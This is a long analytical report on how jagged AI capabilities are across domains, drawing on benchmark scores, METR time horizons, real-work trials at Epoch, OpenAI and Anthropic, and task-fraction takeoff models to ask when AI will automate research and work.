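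In November 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI looked for further dimensions using a statistical method that finds the main patterns in how models' scores differ. The largest pattern was general capability. The second had models that were good at working as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics at one end, and models with the opposite profile at the other. He called it "Claudiness" because Claude models were the clearest examples of the first group. A year later, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 differed in much the same way, with Astra ahead in mathematics and Fable in software engineering.

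These differences between companies are small when measured in time. Astra's mathematics score was 6 points above its software engineering score, which is about five months of progress at 15 index points a year, or two and a half months at 29. But both scales compare models only with other models, so the gap means that Astra is more skewed towards mathematics than its rivals are. It doesn't measure how far Astra's profile of abilities is from a human's, and weaknesses that all the models share could be much larger.

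Epoch AI found that scores rose quickly and consistently over a year in research mathematics, coding, visual understanding and common-sense reasoning. This is good evidence that AI is improving at more than mathematics and code. It doesn't show that the weaker domains are catching up, because scores can rise in every domain while the gaps between them stay the same.

Some evidence suggests that AI capabilities in domains where answers are harder to check have not kept pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempt without outside tools, but there was only about a year of data from before the first reasoning models, too little for a firm conclusion. If only checkable domains sped up, the others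 have fallen further behind, even if they are improving as fast as before.

### Time horizons across domains

Time horizons offer a way round the problem of incomparable scores, because METR measures difficulty in human working time. People complete a set of tasks and METR records how long they take. It then runs an AI on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log *h* − log *t*)))

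Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task, *β* sets how quickly the AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon on software tasks doubled about every seven months.

In July 2025 METR used existing benchmarks to estimate AI time horizons in nine domains. Horizons were growing exponentially in nearly all of them, at doubling rates that Margondai and colleagues describe as broadly similar. But the horizon for operating a computer by looking at the screen was 40 to 100 times shorter than the horizons for software and reasoning.

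If two domains double at the same rate, a ratio between their horizons converts directly into a lag:

lag = log₂(ratio) × doubling time

A ratio of 40 is 5.3 doublings and a ratio of 100 is 6.6, so with a doubling time of four months, computer use was about 21 to 27 months behind. Equal doubling times would keep the ratio constant, so on this evidence the profile was neither evening out nor becoming more jagged. The main exception was self-driving cars, which improved more slowly and so were falling further behind.

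By early 2026 a large gap had also appeared within programming. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimated that time horizons were around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than on METR's own suite. Redwood, a safety research group, also considered a ratio well above 100 plausible. It had expected a ratio of about 4. At the 2025 doubling time of 3.5 months, a ratio of 4 corresponds to 7 months of progress, a ratio of 20 to about 15 months, and a ratio of 100 to about 23 months.

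Redwood's explanation is that easy checking helps both during training and on the job. A model can write its own tests and correct its work until they pass, so poor decisions do little lasting damage. In one trial, Redwood gave models two software projects that would take people between 3 and 30 years, and the models completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On a hard AI research problem whose results were also easy to check, they made a few days' to slightly more than a week's progress, because they were bad at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue. This suggests that easy checking is not enough when a task also needs good ideas.

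Redwood found that "taste" and judgment were improving much more slowly than general agentic skill. It suggested that, outside heavily trained domains, taste and judgment depend mostly on pre-training, which it guessed advances two or three times more slowly than AI overall. If so, judgment makes four to six months' worth of progress each year and falls another six to eight months behind. But Redwood thought pre-training might speed up in 2026, which would narrow the difference.

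None of these ratios is very precise. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, a gap of more than a year of progress at recent doubling times. The suite had too few very long tasks to distinguish between strong models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

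METR's time horizon trend is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to include uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would not change the lags between domains if it affected them all equally, but if it affected software and not office work, it would lengthen or shorten the lag between those two by about four months.

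Equal steps in human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks without assuming a straight-line relationship. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In the 2025 comparison, horizons for using a computer were only a few minutes. If longer computer-use tasks are also hardly any harder in this range, which nobody has shown, the lag was shorter than the ratio implied, and AI could have caught up quickly without any special breakthrough.

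### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR's new task suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*.

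On tasks with checkable answers, the exponential trend continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report from The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures fit earlier measurements well. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in November 2025, and three doublings at that rate would bring it to 40 hours in about 11 months. This progress is also faster than Cotra, a well-informed forecaster, expected in January, when her median guess for the end of 2026 was 24 hours and she gave only a one-in-five chance of more than about 40.

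The pace is about twice the average for 2019 to 2025 but almost the same as in 2025 alone, for which Redwood estimated a doubling time of roughly 3.5 months. Progress this fast shortens the lags only if it extends to the weaker domains, and METR's new tasks give some indication of whether it does.

In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Designing evaluations is the researchers' own job, and no automatic test can determine whether an evaluation is worth running. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The model's only output in this task is a judgment, so it cannot make up for a poor one by iterating.

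The press accounts conflict on how good the AI-designed evaluations were. Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of them useful, but also that newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on work requiring judgment. Some of the conflict could be explained if an evaluation can be just good enough to pass as competent without being one METR would use, but this is a guess.

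AI moved from clearly below a professional standard to around it in a year, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it cannot learn judgment at all. This progress was still slow compared with the software horizon, which went from about five hours to about a week over nearly the same period. The most natural reading is that judgment lags behind software, though nobody can yet say by how many months. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

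OpenAI published comparable evidence in *Research acceleration* (2026), two days before METR's update. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models did worse on tasks employees had assigned in the course of their work than on METR's original suite. Success also varied widely between kinds of research work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. The failure rate on these coding tasks is evidence that programming is not uniformly a strength.

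Naam (2026) uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that the gap is large and growing. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, METR-style estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found on its own tasks and 41 times as long as Google's. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, those ratios amount to lags of 18 and 19 months. In early 2026, Redwood had estimated that METR's suite and random internal tasks differed by a factor of only 2 or 3, or about four to six months, and did not think the difference was growing rapidly.

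Together, the estimates suggest that the gap widened sharply within a year, but they are not really comparable. Naam's long horizons are projected from models' ECI scores, not measured directly, and any error in the conversion would distort his ratios. Redwood's figure was an informed impression. Naam's claim that OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly than the projections from June to October is better evidence of a widening gap, because it compares rates of growth, but it covers only four months.

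### What happened to the famous weak spots

A few AI weaknesses became famous because people found the tasks easy and the failures looked absurd. The table shows results for three of them, including two versions of the ARC-AGI puzzles. The human figures come from the benchmarks' makers.

| Test | People | AI when the test came out | Later AI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, visual puzzles | 62% of attempts | Under 5%, March 2025 | 85%, February 2026 |
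| ARC-AGI-3, unfamiliar games | 100% | Under 1%, March 2026 | 63% or 99.9%, September 2026 |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 72% | 12%, April 2024 | 75%, March 2026 |
| ClockBench, analog clocks | 89% | 13%, September 2025 | 50%, spring 2026 |

The ARC-AGI puzzles have the longest history. François Chollet published the first version in 2019. GPT-3 scored 0% on it in 2020, and GPT-4o only about 5% in 2024. In December 2024, an experimental version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, above the human average. Publicly available models took longer to pass that average, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was still below it in 2025.

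On the second version of the test, leading systems again solved almost none of the puzzles at first, while people solved them in a median of 2.2 minutes. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think passed the human success rate within 11 months. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the third version came about six months after that version's release, and they differ because of the software around the model. The time from a test's release to human-level scores fell from more than five years to less than one.

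That is striking, but it does not show how quickly AI's weaknesses disappear in general. ARC-AGI is among the most publicised tests in the field, a computer can mark it, and a record on it is good advertising. Each new version also replaced one on which AI had improved. Earlier models could not have played the games either, so the new versions exposed existing weaknesses that nobody had measured.

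AI took longer to match people at using a computer. OSWorld tests whether an AI can do tasks such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed the human score in March 2026, on a corrected version of the benchmark, almost two years after the original came out. OpenAI's o3 had already reached 88% on GPQA in December 2024, well above the experts, so AI passed PhD-level scientists at science questions about 15 months before it passed ordinary people at using a desktop. The gap would be even longer if AI were compared with ordinary people on both benchmarks.

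OSWorld's tasks are short, so passing them does not show that an AI is a competent office worker. TheAgentCompany simulates a software firm where agents browse the web, write code and message simulated colleagues. In the results that Margondai and colleagues cite, the best agents completed about 30% of its tasks alone. Agents had become better at operating a computer but still struggled to complete longer work on it.

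Analog clocks are the oddest case. A program can generate and mark clock puzzles as easily as the crossing-line puzzles that models struggled with in 2024. Yet the best model scored 13% in September 2025 on ClockBench, which includes unusual dials and hands. Stanford University's AI Index reported a score of 50% for the best model the following spring, still far below people. Companies may have seen little money in clock reading, or the way models process images may make it difficult, in which case they should struggle with other visual tasks too.

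Other visual weaknesses persisted. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) listed counting the objects in an image and reasoning about physical space among the simple-looking tasks that leading systems struggled with. It also listed recovering from basic errors during longer pieces of work. A puzzle takes minutes to set and mark, but it takes much longer to test whether an AI can recover from its mistakes over a week, or to train it to do so.

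Humans used to have a clear advantage on long tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, the best agents of 2024 scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. METR's new time horizons suggest that this advantage has shrunk a great deal on tasks with checkable results. The human advantage in physical work has shrunk less. Margondai and colleagues cite the 2026 AI Index, which reports that robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks.

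## How AI performs on real work

Benchmark tasks have to be easy to set and score, but much paid work is hard to turn into tasks like that. To find out how close AI is to doing a job, researchers have run trials with tasks from real workplaces, and AI companies have begun to publish records of how their own staff use AI.

### The consultants' experiment

The term "jagged frontier" comes from a 2023 study that is still one of the clearest demonstrations of the idea. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and their co-authors randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

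About half of the consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market, a job with 18 parts that included brainstorming and marketing. The others advised a company on which of its three brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with staff. The researchers designed the brand problem so that the spreadsheet looked complete but led to the wrong answer unless the consultant also noticed details in the interview notes.

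On the shoe task, consultants with AI completed 12% more of the work, worked 25% faster and produced results that graders rated more than 40% better than those of consultants without it. On the brand task, about 84% of the consultants without AI gave the right answer, compared with 70% of those who had GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also been given an introduction to prompts. Graders gave the AI users' written recommendations higher marks even when the recommendations were wrong.

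Because the researchers assigned people at random, the AI must have caused these differences. In a company's own records, by contrast, the heaviest AI users may simply be the keenest or most able employees. However, the researchers chose one task because GPT-4 would be good at it and designed the other to make GPT-4 fail. The experiment therefore shows that the frontier is jagged, but not how much of a consultant's work lies on either side of it. It also measured uplift, which was well above 1 for the shoe task and arguably below 1 for the brand task, and did not test whether AI could do either task alone.

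### Epoch's attempts to automate itself

Epoch AI has tested AI working without a human partner. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over his own job to AI agents. Hong and colleagues recall that the agents failed every task, though Ho forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. Epoch AI presented his attempt as a method others could copy: pick tasks that people regularly do at work, let AI try them, and check again later.

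In October, Kelly Hong and Greg Burnham gave six leading models 11 tasks from five areas of Epoch's work: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, one attempt at each task, and no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

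The best models were good at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, but fell short when they had to design an informative experiment or interpret its results. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even with the well-defined work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% on Epoch's scoring rubric.

Hong graded the November round by hand, and none of the six models met Epoch's employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two nearly tie on the ECI. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 has a record ECI score of 174. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model gained 17 points in about a month, while OpenAI's gained none.

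Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why AI performs differently on benchmarks and real work. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to grade, and their makers often calibrate them to earlier AI models instead of to people. Companies also sometimes train models for a particular benchmark. An index built from such benchmarks could therefore give two models the same score when one is much better at Epoch's work.

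Fable 5.2 averaged 82% but passed no tasks, so whether it counts as able to do the job depends on the rule. It would qualify under a rule that requires an average of 80%, but would score zero under one that counts the fraction of tasks passed. The human standard also matters. Two Claude models matched a contractor, but not an employee, at analysing a data centre, so whether AI has already crossed the threshold for that task depends on which of the two Epoch would otherwise have hired.

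The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes the other weaknesses harder to fix. A failed test shows an agent that its program needs more work, but an agent that prefers its own dull chart to a designer's better one has no reason to revise it.

Epoch's trials are closer to a real job than most benchmarks, but they are small. A model that could meet the standard on 24% of such tasks would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of failing all 11 in a single round. Testing more models adds little evidence, because models tend to share the same weaknesses. Epoch is also a small research organisation with high standards, and another employer might have accepted some of the work it marked down.

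### One deliverable or a whole project

Two larger tests of paid work give such different results that they hardly seem to be about the same technology.

OpenAI introduced GDPval in September 2025. Professionals in 44 occupations supplied tasks based on their own work, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compared the AI's version with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. People usually quote the share of comparisons that the AI won or tied, which was just under half for the best model at launch. By May 2026, it was about 85% for frontier models, according to Every (2026).

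That is a high score. If two workers are equally good and graders call a share *t* of the comparisons ties, each worker wins or ties in

(1 + *t*) / 2

of them. For 85% to mean mere equality, 70% of the comparisons would have to be ties. Unless ties are that common, the AI's deliverables are now better on average than the professionals'.

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animations, architectural plans and video games. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and people judge whether a client would accept the result as commissioned work. When the index came out in October 2025, the best of six agents succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

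In the same autumn, AI matched or beat professionals on nearly half the tasks in one test and completed 2.5% of the projects in the other. The 2.5% figure is too old to describe the models of late 2026, but a newer test from the University of California, Berkeley, produced a similar pattern, according to The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’*. Leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored below 25% on professional workflows and averaged 2.6% on the hardest ones.

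Part of the difference comes from project length. Suppose an AI gets each part of a project right 85% of the time, its mistakes are independent, and a client rejects the project if any part is wrong.

| Parts in the project | Chance that the client accepts it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 85% |
| 4 | 52% |
| 10 | 20% |
| 20 | 4% |

An agent that succeeds on 85% of individual parts has only a 4% chance of completing a project with 20 parts, assuming each part succeeds or fails independently. It would do much better if it could find and fix its own mistakes, which is one reason poor judgment of its own work is so damaging. Raising the success rate per part to 98% would raise the chance of completing the project to 67%. Performance on whole projects can therefore stay near zero for years and then climb quickly.

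The tests also differ in their standards and the types of work they cover. GDPval compares the AI's work with that of one expert, which may be below the expert's usual standard, while the Remote Labor Index requires work that a client would accept. GDPval's tasks mostly produce documents, spreadsheets and slides, whereas many of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index produce video, sound or three-dimensional models, which language models handle less well.

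METR's original study of time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that AI did much worse on less structured, "messier" tasks. But it found little evidence that AI was improving more slowly on the somewhat more realistic tasks tested. If that holds more widely, AI will reach a given threshold later on messy tasks, but the delay will not keep growing.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index would give very different dates for "worker-level" AI. AI has probably passed professionals on the single deliverables that GDPval tests, but a year ago it could complete very few of the whole freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. A drop-in remote worker would have to do more than either test requires, because a freelance project comes with a brief and an agreed end, while an employee often has to work out what needs doing.

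Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think GDPval is wrong to choose fields by their share of the economy. They expect AI's effects to be concentrated in a few fields, so their own benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks from areas such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and leaves out government and real estate.

GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx despite being poor at software engineering, but it was well behind Fable 5.2 on Epoch's tasks, so two tests of "real work" rank the two models differently. GDPx's selection is sensible for finding out where frontier models will have the largest effects. It is less suitable for dating a milestone that covers most of the economy, because the industries it leaves out may include some of AI's weakest points.

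### OpenAI's automated research intern

AI companies have much more data on real work than any outside trial has, because their researchers give AI agents tasks all day. OpenAI has used its records to declare a milestone.

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI set itself the goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. On 6 September 2026, it announced that it had reached the goal, which it defined as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and judged the result.

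The records show a large change in how OpenAI's researchers work. Until June 2026, the research organisation's agents ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Several teams held office hours to help colleagues with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

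However, an agent can run all night without producing anything useful, so running time doesn't measure output. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI had much more computing power by then, which would have allowed more experiments anyway. The company warns that research is unlikely to speed up as much as these figures have risen, because the remaining bottleneck tasks will take up more of people's time.

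In its November report, OpenAI said agents completed 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen reports that this average covers wide differences between tasks, from a 79% success rate for checks on training runs to about 25% for complex inference code.

Whether OpenAI has an automated intern therefore depends on the rule.

| Rule | Evidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|
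| Does some well-defined tasks of a few days, with human direction | OpenAI's measurements, September | Yes |
| Does most two-to-four-hour tasks without help | 46%, November | Not quite |
| Is reliable at every main kind of task | About 25% on complex inference code | No |
| A researcher prefers it to a human intern for most tasks | One senior researcher's view, July | Yes, for him |

The researcher in the last row is Noam Brown of OpenAI, who told The Information in July that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. Working for OpenAI may bias him, but someone who manages interns is well placed to make this comparison.

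OpenAI's official definition is close to the loosest of the five rules for reading a profile. Because of the word "including", the system has to complete only some of the tasks that take a few days, not most of them. The phrase "under human direction" also lets people cover for its weaknesses. In the six months before the September announcement, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Human interns need a lot of help too, so this doesn't make the label unreasonable, but meeting the definition is a much weaker achievement than the word "automated" suggests.

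The jump from 23% to 46% is hard to interpret because researchers choose which tasks to give to AI. If they delegated only checks on training runs and inference code, and the success rates stayed fixed at 79% and 25%, the overall rate would still change with the mix of tasks.

| Share of delegated tasks that are checks | Overall success rate |
|---|---|
| 20% | 36% |
| 50% | 52% |
| 80% | 68% |

The overall rate could nearly double without any improvement in the AI if people learned what it was good at. However, OpenAI found that researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks as the year went on. If the tasks within the two-to-four-hour group also became harder, the AI improved by more than the figures show.

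For the September announcement, OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether agents had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Those are likely to be the tasks that are hard to check, where AI tends to be weakest, so the published success rates may be too high for research as a whole, even if they are right for the tasks OpenAI could score.

Some work hardly appears in the records. OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of more than sixty research tasks, grouped into six phases from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Output in every phase grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total, and people still set priorities and decided which ideas to pursue. These records can't show whether AI would be bad at choosing a research direction, because researchers seldom let it choose one.

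Companies report how AI performs on the tasks people chose to hand over. Testing it on a random sample of all the tasks in a research team's week, including those nobody would normally delegate, would remove much of this selection bias. It would also waste a lot of the team's time, which may be why companies report on the chosen tasks instead.

### Anthropic's faster progress

METR has tried to measure the overall effect of this AI assistance. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work but no other payment.

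They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were far from certain, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the earlier pace was 15 points a year, the new one is about 29. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR says this estimate may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

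METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power that goes into training models) did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. If "80%" means 80% of the extra speed, AI on its own would have raised the pace to

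1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

times the old rate.

Outsiders can't check that guess. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to remove information that could help other AI developers go faster. METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question. METR also found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

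Most of the public evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is good evidence that AI's strong abilities are improving faster but poor evidence that its weak ones are.

### A threshold for effects

Anthropic's safety policy contains an unusual single-threshold milestone, which depends on the pace of AI research rather than what AI can do. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), overall progress in capabilities must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the speedup must plausibly be due to AI automating research.

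Like Cotra's self-sufficient AI population, this milestone can be defined without a list of tasks. A weakness matters only as much as it slows research, so the AI could be very bad at half of a researcher's tasks and still meet the threshold.

But it has not been any easier to tell when the milestone is reached. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the unpublished version of Anthropic's risk report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, and METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2.

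METR judges it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by 15 July (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic wrote in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the review or see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

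Jaggedness explains only some of this disagreement. A confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 would leave the date in doubt even if AI were equally good at everything. The milestone's wording is also ambiguous. If progress has to be twice as fast because of AI alone, Anthropic hasn't reached the milestone, since METR's best guesses imply a speedup of about 1.7 times. If progress has to be about twice as fast and AI only has to be the main reason, Anthropic has roughly reached it.

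### Large effects before parity

Cotra explains that AI would have to speed up researchers' work by much more than a factor of 2 to double the overall pace.

AI improves partly because companies use more computing power for training and partly because researchers find better methods. Let *c* be the yearly progress that comes from computing power and *s* the yearly progress that comes from better methods. If computing power keeps growing at the old rate, better methods have to supply all the extra progress. To double the total, they must arrive faster by a factor of

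(2(*c* + *s*) − *c*) / *s* = 2 + *c*/*s*

The factor is 2.5 if computing power previously contributed half as much as better methods, and 3 if it contributed equally. Cotra estimates about 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because AI may not be responsible for all of the acceleration.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Finding better methods 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Her estimate of the required uplift is about 10, but it is very uncertain.

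The figure is sensitive to how much weight she gives labour relative to experiments. If labour had half the weight of experiments, a third of the total, researchers would need 8 to 27 times as much labour even before the easy ideas ran out. If labour had twice the weight of experiments, they would need about 3 to 5 times as much.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, close to her estimate, but such reports are weak evidence. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey, partly because previous research had shown that people judge uplift badly. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use the AI tools of the time, yet they believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

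Even a much smaller uplift would be remarkable, given how far AI still is from doing research by itself. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch tested whether leading models could discover a new training technique as good as one from a recent human paper they had not seen. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best efforts achieved 15% of the human paper's improvement.

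The two findings are compatible because people and AI have different weaknesses. A researcher who knows which idea is worth testing may still spend most of the week writing code, fixing equipment and watching experiments run. An AI that takes over those tasks makes the researcher much faster, even if it would have picked a bad idea on its own. OpenAI's records fit this account, with agents writing code and monitoring experiments while people set the direction.

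In its May review, METR also faulted Anthropic's argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Anyone who watched only for a milestone such as the Superhuman AI Researcher would have overlooked the same possibility. METR estimated that AI had already raised the pace of progress at one company by more than half, at a time when published tests still showed agents failing at research on their own. Several forecasters shortened their timelines after the assessment for this reason.

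The comparison is not exact. Epoch tested publicly available models, while Anthropic's researchers have stronger unreleased ones and can use far more computing power on each task. Epoch's research test also used a single human paper as its standard, and a different paper might have been easier or harder to match. The 15% may understate how well the models that were speeding up Anthropic's research could do research on their own.

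## Models that count the fraction of tasks automated

A forecast with a single arrival date has no obvious way to represent an AI that speeds up a company's research by more than half but cannot yet do research alone. Task-fraction models can represent it because they track the share of the work that AI can do and how that share affects output and further progress.

The further apart the crossing dates are, the more information such a model provides beyond a single date. If the dates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of two years, AI takes 4.7 years to go from half of the tasks to 99%. With a standard deviation of three months, it takes only seven months, and a forecaster would lose little by naming one date.

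### Davidson's takeoff model

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, models how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. Davidson weighted tasks by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would find automation profitable and could make the necessary changes within a year if they tried. Several later models build on this one.

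The model arranges tasks by difficulty on a scale of effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Halving the number of calculations an algorithm needs counts the same as doubling the number of chips. Davidson illustrates this with Hans Moravec's picture of a landscape under a rising tide, where higher ground represents tasks that AI reaches later. Arithmetic and chess are already under water, while art and science are still on high ground.

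His best guess was that automating every cognitive task would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating the first 20%, though he thought anything from 10 to 100 million times was plausible. This ratio represents jaggedness in the model because it sets how much AI has to improve between the early crossing dates and the last one. The evidence for his estimate was weak. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggested a ratio of about 100, while the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 led him to guess about 100,000.

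At each step, the simulation calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and looks up the fraction of tasks that AI can do. It then works out how much this adds to the economy and to research on chips and algorithms, and the extra money and research increase the effective compute at the next step. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, going from 20% to 100% of tasks took about 5 years, compared with about 12 without help from AI. When he ran 10,000 simulations with varied assumptions, the median was about 3 years. A tenth took less than 10 months and a tenth took more than 12 years.

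The model's original median date for full automation of cognitive work was 2043. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that updating the model for faster growth in computing power and faster algorithmic progress since that estimate moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Davidson finds that jaggedness can bring full automation forward, contrary to the intuition that it delays human-level AI. If the difficulty of the last task is fixed, a wider spread in task difficulty means that the easier tasks are automated sooner, so AI starts helping with research sooner. The transition takes longer but ends earlier. If the spread instead comes from a few tasks that are much harder than anyone expected, full automation arrives later. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether AI is jagged because some tasks are unusually easy for it or because some are unusually hard.

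### The bottleneck arithmetic

How much partial automation raises output depends on how well plenty of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. Suppose a job consists of many equally important tasks, and let *y*ᵢ be the amount of task *i* that gets done. Total output is

*Y* = [average of *y*ᵢ^*r*]^(1/*r*)

This is the family of averages that Fourati applied to test scores. Here *r* is negative, so the scarcest tasks count most. The further *r* falls, the less the tasks can substitute for one another, until output equals the amount of the scarcest task.

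Now let AI take over a fraction *f* of the tasks and do unlimited amounts of them at no cost. Raising an unlimited amount to a negative power gives zero, so those tasks drop out of the sum. The people who used to do them move to the remaining tasks, and each of those gets 1/(1 − *f*) times as much labour as before. If output was 1 at the start, it becomes

*Y* = [(1 − *f*) × (1/(1 − *f*))^*r*]^(1/*r*) = (1 − *f*)^(1/*r* − 1)

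| Tasks automated | No substitution | *r* = −2 | *r* = −1 | *r* = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.8 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 32 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
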